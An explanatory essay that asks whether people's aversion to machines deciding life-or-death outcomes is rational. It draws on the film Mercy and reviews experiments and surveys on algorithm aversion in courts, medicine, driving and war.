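# Whether aversion to automated decisions over one's life is a rational response

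## What the question is, and what "rational" can mean here

Many people object to a machine deciding whether they live or die, especially when they can't ask anyone to reconsider. In an automated life-or-death decision, a machine determines whether a particular person (the "decision subject") lives or dies, and no human chooses the outcome in that case. The aversion at issue is a preference or feeling against the machine as decider that remains after people hear that it does as well as a human. Some think this aversion is a harmful emotional bias, while others think it responds to something real. They disagree partly about what "rational" means and partly about which feature of these decisions people mind.

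### The Mercy court

The January 2026 thriller *Mercy* combines all the features of automated decisions that people might mind. In its near-future Los Angeles, an AI judge named Maddox presides over a court that tries violent crimes without lawyers or juries. The Associated Press critic Lindsey Bahr notes that defendants there are presumed guilty until they prove their innocence. Chris Raven, a detective who championed the court, wakes up in its chair and learns that he is accused of stabbing his wife to death. In Scraps from the Loft's *Mercy (2026)*, an unofficial transcript, the court has already executed eighteen people, and the judge has put the probability of Raven's guilt at 97.5%, well over the 80% that triggers a trial. He gets ninety minutes and access to the city's cameras, phones and servers. If the figure hasn't dropped below 92% by then, the chair will kill him with a sonic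 pulse.

Ma, in *SXSW Sydney*, a press report written before the film's release, gets the rule backwards by saying that the court would execute the detective if the likelihood of his guilt fell below 92%. Under that rule, Raven would be safe at 97.5%, and strong evidence of his innocence would lead to his execution. In the transcript, the judge says that the trial stops early only if the figure falls below 92%, and Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases*, gives the same rule. Ma is right that the court hears no appeals.

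A threshold of 92% means the court accepts some wrongful deaths by design. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, a defendant who dies with a score of exactly 92% has an 8% chance of being innocent, and eighteen such defendants would include 1.44 innocent people on average (18 × 0.08). A human court that convicted at the same level of confidence would kill innocent people at the same rate, so this objection is to the threshold and applies equally to human judges.

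In the film, the law bars AI systems from directly taking part in killing a human, so the chair runs on a closed system that Judge Maddox does not control. Maddox can do no more than end the trial before the time is up. I doubt this would comfort any defendant. It is still an automated life-or-death decision, because death is the default, Maddox's estimate alone determines whether the default takes effect, and no human chooses the outcome.

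### What there is to object to

Raven could object to dying, to execution being irreversible, to having no say, or to being judged by a machine. Changing the case a little at a time separates these objections.

A defendant sentenced to death by an automated judge would object to dying even if he were guilty, if the judge were human, or if he were dying of a tumour instead. He objects to the sentence's irreversibility because the verdict may be wrong. If he knew it was correct, he would object much less to its permanence but just as much to dying. Harm can also be irreversible without death, as it would be if a court blinded its prisoners.

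Suppose the court gave Raven a month to gather evidence and then a second hearing. The penalty would still be death, but he could no longer complain that nobody would listen. Or suppose a human judge replaced Maddox and kept the time limit, the threshold and the chair. Any objection Raven still had to Maddox but not to the human judge would be an objection to machines as such. Chakravarti, who studies juries, makes this kind of objection when she argues that the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judgment, and that jurors must attend to the quality of their doubt, while an AI tool registers only its quantity.

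Someone who says that no machine should decide who dies may have one or more of these in mind, and the statement alone is not enough to tell which.

### Recourse and finality

From here on, recourse means any way the decision subject can contest, delay or change a decision. Finality means that nobody can undo a decision, or compensate for it, once it has taken effect. Having no say and irreversibility are easy to confuse because lawyers call a decision "final" when nobody can appeal it any further.

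A motorist who has lost her last appeal against a fine has no recourse left. The fine is legally final, but the state could still refund it with interest, so it is not final in the sense that matters here. An execution cannot be undone, but until it happens the prisoner can appeal or ask for clemency. The Marshall Project reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, commuted a condemned man's sentence to life without parole, and that 18% of death row prisoners in the United States have been executed since the death penalty returned fifty years ago. Appeals and pardons do not account for all the others, but each prisoner's sentence could still be changed while they lived.

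By this definition Raven has a good deal of recourse. He calls witnesses, searches company emails and sends his partner to walk the crime scene. But he has too little time, and no recourse once it runs out. The film shows why recourse after the deadline matters through David Webb, the first person the court executed. Two years after his death, his brother gets the judge to reopen the case, and records confirm Webb's alibi that the two brothers were on the phone when the murder took place. Correcting the court's file can no longer help Webb. A police detective was also at fault, having hidden Webb's phone to make sure that the first trial ended in a conviction. A human judge working from the same doctored file might well have convicted him too.

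### Four senses of "rational"

A person who calls the aversion rational, or irrational, could mean at least four things:

1. It serves the person's ends. Having the aversion, or acting on it, tends to get them what they want, such as staying alive.
2. It rests on justified beliefs, for instance about how often the machine is wrong.
3. The emotion fits its object. A fitting emotion is one whose object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having, as fear fits what is dangerous.
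4. It answers to a moral reason, such as a promise, or a duty to hear people out before harming them.

We can speak of reasons for a feeling, though it may seem odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains a normative reason as a consideration that favours a response, and observes that this relation looks the same for emotions as for actions. An upcoming election, for example, can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse.

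Raven's terror is rational in the first sense but not the third. It fits, since the chair really is about to kill him, but it also hurts his defence. Some twenty minutes into the trial his score has not moved, and the judge tells him that his emotions are distracting him from the 5.5 points he must lose. An emotion can also have moral merit without fitting. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, describes the case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. His guilt does not fit, because he did nothing wrong, but he deserves admiration for feeling it.

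An invented case separates all four. A woman needs a liver, and a program decides who gets the next one. She has read a health ministry report that the program misjudges patients with her condition, and she has no grounds to doubt it. But the report is wrong, and the program keeps more of these patients alive than the hospital's panel of doctors did. The hospital also promised her that a doctor would review her case, and no doctor has. Her aversion to the program rests on a justified belief and responds to a moral reason, the broken promise. But if she gets her way and the panel decides, her chance of surviving goes down. Her fear of the program as the more dangerous decider also does not fit, because the program is less dangerous than the panel.

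Aversion to automated decisions is a preference for one decider over another. Any decision that may kill someone is dangerous, so fear of it is fitting whoever decides. Raven's fear is fitting, but that does not yet give him grounds to prefer a human judge with the same chair. He would have such grounds only if the machine were more dangerous, or worse in some other way that the feeling responds to.

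People can also talk past each other by using "rational" in different senses. Evidence that the aversion leads to deaths bears on the first sense, and the reply that a state owes its citizens a human hearing bears on the fourth, so both could be correct.

### Explaining an attitude and justifying it

Explaining why people are averse to automated decisions is different from justifying the aversion. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons illustrates the difference with Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag. His hatred of Paraguayans and his belief that this is an effective way to destroy them explain his action but don't justify it.

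A person can also have a reason without being moved by it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice gives him a reason not to jump, but because he doesn't know about it, that reason plays no part in his decision.

Suppose a psychologist traced someone's dislike of machine judges entirely to films like *Mercy*. This would explain the dislike but leave open whether there are good reasons to dislike machine judges, because those reasons, if there are any, don't depend on how this person came to feel as she does. Equally, a philosopher who lists excellent reasons against machine judges has not shown that anyone's aversion comes from those reasons.

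Origins still matter to some of the four senses of "rational". The second concerns what a person's beliefs rest on, and a belief about error rates picked up from a thriller is unjustified even if it is true. A debunking argument is a similar objection to a judgement as a whole, namely that it is unjustified because what causes it does not track the truth.

### The matched comparison

A matched comparison isolates the objection to machines by offering a choice between a human and a machine decider that are otherwise alike, including in accuracy, speed and recourse. If someone who objected to Maddox has no preference between the two, she was objecting to something the matching removed, such as a high error rate or the missing appeal. If she still prefers the human, then either it matters to her that the decider is a machine, or she does not quite believe that the two are equal. The second possibility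 is hard to rule out, since telling people that a machine is as accurate as a judge does not make them believe it.

Comparisons between real deciders rarely come close to this. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which three AI jurors acquitted a teenager for lack of evidence that he shared a criminal intent. In the real case, a judge had quickly convicted him, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. The deciders differed, but we cannot tell from the verdicts alone which was more accurate.

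Surveys can stipulate the match, though they often stipulate only part of it. In one question in *Position* (2026), respondents rank several AI systems that could make life-or-death decisions for a self-driving car, assuming that all are equally accurate. A system is "accurate" here if it makes the decisions the respondent would make with enough time and information. This holds accuracy constant, but respondents compare machines only with other machines, and the systems differ both in how they reason and in whether the owner can modify them.

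*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, tries to measure objections of principle by asking respondents whether they agree with three statements. One is that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. But a respondent who assumes that autonomous weapons kill more civilians could agree with all three for that reason, and the phrase "without human control" combines an objection to the machine with an objection to having no say. The study notes that testing for objections that depend on outcomes would require questions that vary performance, legality or civilian harm. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone's aversion would persist if human and machine decisions were matched on outcomes and on how much say people had.

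Two deciders can also be equally accurate on average but pose different risks to the same person. A human and a machine might each get 5% of cases wrong, with the human's errors spread evenly across the population and the machine's confined to one tenth of it, where it gets half of all cases wrong. A member of that tenth faces ten times the risk under the machine, which is enough to justify her preference for the human. A fair comparison therefore has to match the deciders' accuracy for the person being judged as well as for the whole population.

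Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only what people prefer, and deciding whether that preference is rational, in any of the four senses, takes further argument. The comparison also can't settle what to do about actual machines, whose speed may be the reason for using them. A ninety-minute murder trial that searches a city's entire data is conceivable only because the judge is a machine, so a human Maddox with the same time limit is only a useful fiction.

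### Where the question arises

The cases come from four settings, and experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found the aversion in all of them, according to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*. In war, a weapons system selects and attacks people without a soldier approving each strike. This use figured in the February 2026 rupture between the AI company Anthropic and the US government, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In punishment, a machine's estimate of guilt or risk would determine a person's sentence, though Chakravarti notes that for now such tools help human judges with decisions like bail. In medicine, a program chooses which patient gets a scarce organ or ventilator, and a patient may die whichever way it chooses. In driving, a car's software chooses whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, before anyone could object.

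## What people object to when machines decide over life and death

Most research on this aversion builds on experiments that found it in decisions about war, punishment, medicine and driving. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine decider, then rated on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for that decider to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. The average of the three ratings measures how permissible participants found the decider, and the aversion is the difference in that average between the group that read about a human and the group that read about a machine.

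In Study 1, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. The average rating was 4.33 among those who read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and 2.80 among those who read that an autonomous program would. The gap was 1.6 times the typical spread of answers within a group (d = 1.60), which is very large for psychology. Still, 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so the average participant in that group was lukewarm about the program, not flatly opposed. The scenario gave no information about how well either the human or the program drives, so anyone who assumed that the program would crash more often had an ordinary reason to rate it lower.

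Study 2 tested parole decisions, which are not a matter of life and death, and found a gap of the same size (d = 1.61). The human deciders were a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations, estimates and decisions. Participants also read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims. Even people with no dislike of machines would probably have preferred a committee of specialists to a general-purpose computer for this decision.

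### Fixing the outcome

In Studies 3 to 6, participants learned how the decision turned out. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military scenario, either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

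| Study | Decision and outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Missile misses its target and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Missile strike, failed or successful | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| 6 | Surgery, the child recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

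The aversion persisted in every case, even when the machine's decision turned out well. In Study 5, some of the 485 participants read that the missile killed the four children, and others read that it killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Participants rated both deciders higher after a success, but the gap between the ratings did not change significantly. In the surgery studies, people rated a machine whose operation had cured Jason (2.71) about as low as a doctor whose operation had killed him (2.81). These figures come from separate samples and slightly different texts, so the comparison is rough.

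The texts in Studies 3 to 5 described the human as having a great capacity for emotional compassion and the machine as totally lacking it, which encourages people to rate the machine lower. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the failed missile strike scenario without these descriptions, and the gap between human and machine shrank only a little, from 1.28 to 1.12. They also left the descriptions out of Study 6.

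Bigman and Gray conclude from these studies that people are not simply assuming that machines will decide worse, but the design does not support so strong a conclusion. Telling participants how one decision turned out does not establish how accurate the decider is, because a bad decider can get lucky. Someone who reads that HealthComp operated and Jason recovered may still think that HealthComp gets most such cases wrong, and she is asked whether it should be making these decisions at all. Success raised everyone's ratings, which suggests that people do treat a single outcome as evidence about the decider, but it is weak evidence, and they may have started with a much lower opinion of the machine.

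### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to a belief that moral decisions require a full human mind. In Studies 2 to 6, participants also rated the decider's agency, meaning its ability to think, plan and communicate, and its experience, meaning its ability to feel things such as pain, fear and happiness. They credited the machines with some agency (2.3 to 2.8 out of 5) but almost no experience (1.1 to 1.3).

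A mediation analysis then tested whether these ratings could account for the aversion, by measuring how much the gap between human and machine shrank after controlling for the ratings. In the failed missile strike, the gap shrank by about five sixths and was no longer statistically significant. In the parole study, it shrank by about three fifths and remained significant. When the surgery succeeded, only the ratings of thinking, not those of feeling, helped explain the gap.

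These analyses are weaker evidence than they look because nearly everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for feeling. A low score therefore indicates little more than that the participant read about a machine. The statistics can't easily distinguish people who object because they think the machine feels nothing from people who object because it is a machine and also assume that machines feel nothing.

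A further experiment is a better test because it kept the decider human and varied his mental capacities. The 485 participants read about a Colonel Jones who was high or low in agency (the capacity to think) and high or low in experience (the capacity to feel). He scored 3.24 when he was high in experience and 2.76 when he was low, and the difference for agency was similar (3.27 against 2.71). So people do object more to a decider who feels little, even a human one. But these differences of about half a point are much smaller than the 1.63-point gap between the colonel and CompNet in Study 5. Either the two deficits together matter far more than each does separately, or people object to something else about CompNet.

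### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

The last three studies used Jason's operation again. In Study 7, a hundred people chose who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with advice from HealthComp. Most people saw some value in the machine's advice but objected to letting it decide, while about a third did not want even its advice.

In Study 8, some participants heard HealthComp describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Permissibility ratings did not differ significantly (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may seem uncanny, which would cancel out any benefit. A simpler explanation is that few participants believed HealthComp had feelings, since even the emotional version scored only 1.95 out of 5 for experience.

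Most participants chose a machine over a doctor only when the machine succeeded more often. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose it. Most people, then, would not give up 20 percentage points of success to have a human decide. The other 28% chose the doctor, who would fail five times as often.

The success rate no longer made a significant difference to the ratings when each participant rated only one decider. All participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then that their own decider, human or machine, succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. A machine with a 95% success rate even scored slightly lower than a doctor with a 75% rate (2.63 against 2.94), though the difference fell just short of significance. People seem to use success rates when comparing two options but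 neglect them when considering only whether a machine should make this kind of decision.

Bigman and Gray's closest thing to a matched comparison is a choice between a human and a machine with equal success rates, and 93% of people chose the human. But a forced choice exaggerates weak preferences, because it counts someone who slightly prefers the doctor the same as someone who is horrified by the machine.

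### High stakes, moral stakes and maximising

These experiments did not test whether the aversion is limited to moral decisions or stronger when the stakes are higher. Filiz and colleagues tested the effect of stakes in a 2023 *PLOS ONE* paper. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm with a better record, in situations that ranged from trivial to serious. They rejected the algorithm more often in the serious situations, where choosing the worse decider would do the most harm.

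Serious decisions also tend to be moral ones, and Dietvorst and Bartels tried to separate the effects of seriousness and morality in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022). In two of their studies, about 200 and 400 people considered six decisions about which of two groups should receive something, from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue in a flood. They read that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. The more a decision touched on participants' moral convictions, the more strongly they favoured the human. In the larger study, this held after controlling for how important people thought each decision was, and importance itself had little additional effect. People might therefore object more to an algorithm making a minor decision they see as moral than to one making a high-stakes decision they don't see that way.

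Dietvorst and Bartels think that the underlying objection is to maximising, which means choosing whatever scores best on some measured outcome and ignoring everything else. They first had about 700 participants consider seven decisions that a health insurer makes. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximise. A second group imagined that their own insurer was about to hand one of the seven decisions to an algorithm. They were most inclined to switch companies if the algorithm would decide whether to pay for a prescribed medicine, the decision for which they found maximising least acceptable. They were least inclined to switch if it would choose whom to send advertisements.

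The decisive test was to make a human maximise. About 1,600 people read that either a new employee or a new algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covers, and some also read that the decider would be trained to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. Participants then rated how likely they would be to leave the insurer, from 1 to 5:

| Decider | No training mentioned | Trained to maximise |
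|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training lowered people's opinion of the employee much more than their opinion of the algorithm, presumably because they had already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. It cut the gap between the two from 0.81 to 0.42, so roughly half of the aversion in this case was an objection to a way of deciding that a human can also adopt. The other half remained, possibly because people expected even a trained employee to make exceptions.

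The choice of an insurance company complicates this. The text did not say whose benefits the decider would maximise, and customers may well have suspected it would maximise the company's profits. A hospital that trained its doctors to save as many patients as possible might not have provoked the same reaction.

### Moral advice from machines

Jason's surgeon and the insurance algorithm both act on their decisions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of machines that only give advice, with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first two studies, participants read a dilemma and then a recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find a group of people hiding in a cellar. A utilitarian adviser, who considers only the overall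 good, recommends killing one person to save several, while a non-utilitarian adviser recommends against it.

People trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on it in future, and they would blame a person more for following it. They trusted it less even when they agreed with its advice. Agreeing with an adviser made people expect to agree with it again, but less so when the adviser was the AI. Myers and Everett read this as a belief that good advice from a machine is more likely to be a fluke. People who believe this will not learn much from a single success such as Jason's operation.

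In the last study, participants saw four advisers answer three versions of a dilemma in which a man threatens to blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague. One adviser recommended the killing every time, and another refused every time. A third changed its answer only when the number of people saved rose from five to a thousand, and the fourth only when the employee changed from a man to a woman. Nearly half the participants (48.5%) picked the adviser who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. This supports Dietvorst and Bartels's account of what people expect of machines.

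It does not show that people distrust AI advisers because they expect them to be utilitarian. If that were the only reason, people should have trusted an AI that refused to sacrifice anyone as much as a human who gave the same refusal, but they trusted it less. In the second study, after controlling for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending that someone be killed for the greater good reduced trust in human advisers more than trust in machines.

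### When people accept or prefer the machine

Some experiments find no aversion to algorithms, or find a preference for them. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they called algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst and Bartels point out that experiments with such results have mostly used tasks with little moral content, such as making predictions. Someone can consistently trust a machine's forecast and refuse to let it decide whether Jason has his operation.

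*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy and colleagues, *Frontiers in Psychology*, 2022) is harder to dismiss because it concerns the allocation of scarce resources. People valued impartiality in such decisions and thought AI more capable of it than humans, yet they still preferred a human to decide. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to the biases a human might have. So at least some of the aversion depends on whose faults come to mind. A patient who hears "algorithm" may think of errors and coldness but not of a transplant committee's bias toward people like its own members.

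Qin and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, which pooled 163 studies, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task calls for attention to the individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. A defendant or a transplant patient is likely to think her case needs individual attention, so this pattern predicts that she will resist a machine even if she is convinced it is very capable. The pattern does not settle whether she is right to want that attention, or whether a human would give it to her.

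### Belief or taste

People could be averse to machines because they believe machines do worse, or because they dislike machines however well they do. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, built a model to distinguish these explanations. An evaluator forms an imperfect impression of the quality of a piece of work and approves it if her best estimate of the quality exceeds her dislike of the source. Her estimate combines that impression with what she already believed about humans or algorithms in general.

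Write *m* for the quality she expects from a source before seeing the work, *c* for her dislike of that source, and *k* for the weight of her prior belief relative to the impression. Subscripts *H* and *A* stand for human and algorithm. Under the model's assumption that all the uncertainties follow normal distributions, the algorithm's work has to look better than the human's by this much to win her approval:

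(1 + *k*)(*c*_A − *c*_H) + *k*(*m*_H − *m*_A)

The first term comes from taste and the second from belief. As information about quality improves, *k* falls towards zero, so the second term disappears and the first shrinks to the difference in dislike. Suppose she has no dislike of algorithms but expects them to be one point worse. The algorithm then has to look one point better if her prior belief and her impression count equally (*k* = 1), but only a tenth of a point better if the impression counts ten times as much (*k* = 0.1). If instead she dislikes algorithms by one point and thinks them just as good, the requirement falls from 2 points to 1.1 over the same change in *k*, and more information can't bring it below 1.

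In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged answers to economics questions and learned whether human economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers, so there was no aversion for the model to explain. The two terms could have cancelled out, but Antoniou found no sign of this. The result shows that the aversion is not universal, but it is weak evidence about life-or-death decisions, because nobody is harmed when a participant approves a chatbot's answer about economics.

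The model still helps in interpreting the other experiments. Telling people that HealthComp and Dr. Jones have the same success rate should remove most of the influence of prior beliefs, yet 93% still chose the doctor. If participants accepted the stated success rates, this suggests taste or a moral objection, which would also be classed as taste in the model. But the finding about flukes gives some reason to doubt that they accepted them. A better test would let people watch a machine decide hundreds of life-or-death cases before asking them to choose.

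### "Never" in nine countries

In surveys about weapons, people object strongly in principle to machines deciding over life and death, but they may apply the principle loosely. *Beyond Killer Robots*, the nine-country study published in May 2026, surveyed 9,000 people early that year. In the United Kingdom, agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control averaged 6.13 out of 7. Respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The least popular in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, yet its average rating in the United Kingdom was 3.89, just below the scale's midpoint of 4. In Germany the two averages were 6.17 and 4.15, and in France 6.12 and 4.42.

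If people meant "never" strictly, the ratings of the autonomous system should have been close to 1. Some respondents may have thought of the system as shooting down drones or protecting soldiers under attack, which would make it seem less like a machine deciding who dies. Others may hold the principle sincerely but give it up when faced with an enemy. Or they may agree with almost any solemn statement an interviewer makes about life and death.

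Agreement with the study's three statements of principle had practically no connection with support for the six military uses taken together. It did predict opposition to the fully autonomous lethal system, but a respondent's view of whether AI benefits society was more than four times as strong a predictor. People seem to have a real but narrow objection of principle, which applies to machines that kill without supervision but not to AI that picks out possible targets for a human to approve.

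*Beyond Killer Robots* cites work by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which found that some opposition to autonomous weapons is moral conviction and some depends on what people expect the weapons to do. The three statements can't distinguish between these two kinds of opposition. The survey also can't show that principled opposition causes anyone to reject a weapon, because it measured both at the same time.

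### Whose life it is

Hardly any of these participants were thinking about their own death. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that their participants made dispassionate judgments about other people, and that the aversion might be weaker or stronger in someone with a personal stake. They cite a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues that gives reason to expect some difference. It found that people want self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, except when they are in the car themselves. That study concerned which rule the machine should follow, but people's views on who should decide could depend just as much on whether their own lives are at stake.

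The missile scenario shows how much the participants' viewpoint can differ from the decision subject's. The subject is the suspected terrorist, and the outcome that counts as good in Study 5 is his death. Participants who approved of Colonel Jones approved of him as someone to act on their behalf, but the suspect might not care whether a colonel or a computer had targeted him. In Jason's case, the subject is a child who cannot be asked, and the participant stands in for an absent parent.

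Personal involvement could make people either more or less willing to let a machine decide. A patient who needs the operation has more reason than any onlooker to care about the 95% success rate, and might choose the machine without hesitation. She also has more reason to want somebody she can plead with. The vignettes do not measure that wish, because they neither let anyone contest the decision nor vary whether someone could. Experiments on what people will pay to keep control, and on whether a hearing makes a machine judge seem fairer, come closer to measuring it.

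## The case that the aversion is a costly bias

In one of Bigman and Gray's experiments, more than a quarter of people chose a doctor over a machine that succeeded more often. The law professor Andrew Keane Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that choices like this reflect a bias against machine deciders, and that people pay for it with their lives. He leaves aside whether the bias is unfair to machines, because his complaint is that it harms humans. His argument has four steps:

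1. At many tasks, machines make fewer mistakes than people.
2. People often choose the human anyway, even when they know that the machine does better.
3. The usual explanations for this choice do not justify it.
4. The choice costs lives, health and freedom, so we should use whichever decider performs better.

For the first step, Woods cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that statistical tables predict patients' behaviour better than clinicians do. Reviews of the research across several fields have since supported this claim. Woods adds more recent cases, such as an algorithm that spotted disease doctors had missed on the x-rays of underserved patients.

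His evidence for the second step is more mixed. Surveyed judges showed a clear double standard, assigning more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same conduct and awarding the victim more money. But Woods also cites a survey in which only 36% of patients would consent to robot-assisted surgery. A surgeon normally controls the robot, so the survey is weak evidence of how people view machines that decide. He also contrasts Arizona's shutdown of Uber's self-driving tests, after one of the cars killed a pedestrian, with the state's indifference to the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in 2018. Because Uber had a small test fleet and the human drivers were a whole state's traffic, only deaths per mile could show which was more dangerous.

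### Seven explanations

The third step carries most of the argument. Woods considers seven explanations for the distrust of machines and finds that none justifies it.

People may distrust algorithms partly out of fear of the unfamiliar, as they once feared refrigerators and tractors, but Woods argues that familiarity can make the distrust worse. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people trusted an algorithm until they saw it make a mistake, then lost almost all faith in it, though they forgave human mistakes. This reaction could be reasonable, because every copy of a program shares its faults. A mistake by one driverless car is therefore much better evidence about the rest of its fleet than a mistake by one human driver is about other drivers. But this doesn't excuse people who know the algorithm has the better overall record, since that record already includes its mistakes.

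People also complain that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Woods answers that some algorithms are opaque only because companies keep them secret, and that humans are opaque too. Judges issue orders without giving reasons, and people invent respectable reasons for their decisions afterwards. If he is right, the complaint applies to any decider who won't explain a decision.

Woods compares the fear of losing control to the fear of flying, which therapists treat partly by reminding passengers that they chose to board. That reassurance doesn't apply to a defendant, who never chose to enter the court, although he would have no more control over a human judge. Woods also discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted a computer's warning of an American missile attack. Woods thinks we celebrate such stories because they confirm our fears, and that the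 ordinary benefits of automation far outweigh the limited evidence of runaway systems. This is a fair answer about bail or driving but a poor one about nuclear weapons, where a single failure could kill more people than decades of small improvements had saved.

Woods thinks people who are anxious about jobs have misread the economic forecasts. The forecasts he relies on predate today's AI systems, but he doesn't need them, because the prospect of unemployment is no reason to think that a machine will misjudge your case. Disgust at machines that look almost human is no reason to think so either. A patient who rejected the best doctor because he found her ugly would be making the same mistake.

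A more interesting explanation is that people accept that the algorithm is better on average but gamble on a human, who they think has a better chance of getting the answer almost exactly right. Woods calls this human but hardly sensible, though it can be sensible if only a near-perfect answer is any use. Suppose a patient will die unless her dose is almost exactly right, and the human gets that close in 20% of cases and the algorithm in 10%. She should choose the human even if the algorithm's average error is much smaller. But a verdict of guilty or not guilty can't be nearly right, so this reasoning gives a defendant no reason to prefer a human judge who is wrong more often.

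Finally, people may overrate human judgment, as drivers overrate their own driving. Woods treats the wish for a "human touch" as an example of this, and says that people often define it as something a robot cannot have. But if being judged by someone who knows what death means is valuable in itself, wanting it is not overconfidence.

Rejecting seven explanations also doesn't rule out others. Woods has shifted the burden of proof to people who prefer the human, who now have to say what they get in return for the additional errors.

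### Paying for someone else's preference

Woods accepts that a patient may choose a human surgeon for herself simply because she prefers humans and is willing to bear the risk. He objects when the risk falls on others. He imagines a man called Alfred who takes his child to a less accurate human doctor, and who puts pedestrians at risk by driving himself through town because he distrusts self-driving cars.

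Woods also thinks that people ask whether a machine is risky when they should ask whether it is riskier than the alternative. He compares them to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because of its side effects, without considering the effects of measles.

He would sometimes even accept machines that are worse than humans, if they are likely to improve quickly. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars would kill 120 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. After two years, driverless cars would have killed 40 more people than human drivers would have, and after three years, 10 fewer. But the people who die in the first two years don't benefit from the later improvement, so someone can understand the arithmetic and still object to being among them.

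The driverless-car company Waymo cites a more modest argument from the RAND Corporation, one that doesn't require anyone to accept a driver worse than a human. RAND's researchers modelled the effect of introducing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, compared with waiting years for much safer ones. They found that introducing the cars early would prevent more harm.

### Which causes are mistakes

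Woods treats aversion to machines largely as one problem. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, more carefully separate three cases. People who prefer a human appear to be making a serious mistake if the algorithm does better, may or may not be making one if nobody knows which does better, and are right if the human does better.

Sunstein and Gaffe list twelve causes. They think that aversion is a problem when it comes from bias or missing information, and can be rational when the human knows something the algorithm doesn't or when people care about more than accuracy. They don't grade the causes one by one, but this distinction sorts most of them:

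| Cause | Example | Mistake or not |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to choose for oneself | Making one's own medical decisions | Can be reasonable |
| Moral or emotional qualms | Bail, asylum, treating the critically ill | Disputed |
| Belief in one's own unique skill | A veteran cardiologist | Often a mistake |
| Forgiving humans more easily | Dropping an algorithm after one error | Bias |
| Aversion to loss or risk | A trader ignoring a forecast of losses | Bias |
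| Attachment to beliefs and habits | A driver keeping to his usual pick-up spots | Usually bias |
| Following the crowd | Drivers gathering where others gather | Usually bias |
| Discomfort with new technology | Avoiding automated investment advice | Bias |
| Not understanding how it works | Distrusting a program that recommends jokes | Missing information |
| Thinking the task unsuitable | Naming a child | Can be reasonable |
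| Confidence in a human expert | Trusting a judge's bail decisions | Depends on the expert |
| Factors the algorithm ignores | Whether a promoted employee fits the team | Can be reasonable |

Sunstein and Gaffe point out that the first cause concerns the choice between deciding for oneself and relying on an algorithm, not the choice between an algorithm and another person. It therefore gives a defendant less reason to prefer a human judge than it seems to, because he doesn't decide his own case whether the judge is a person or an algorithm.

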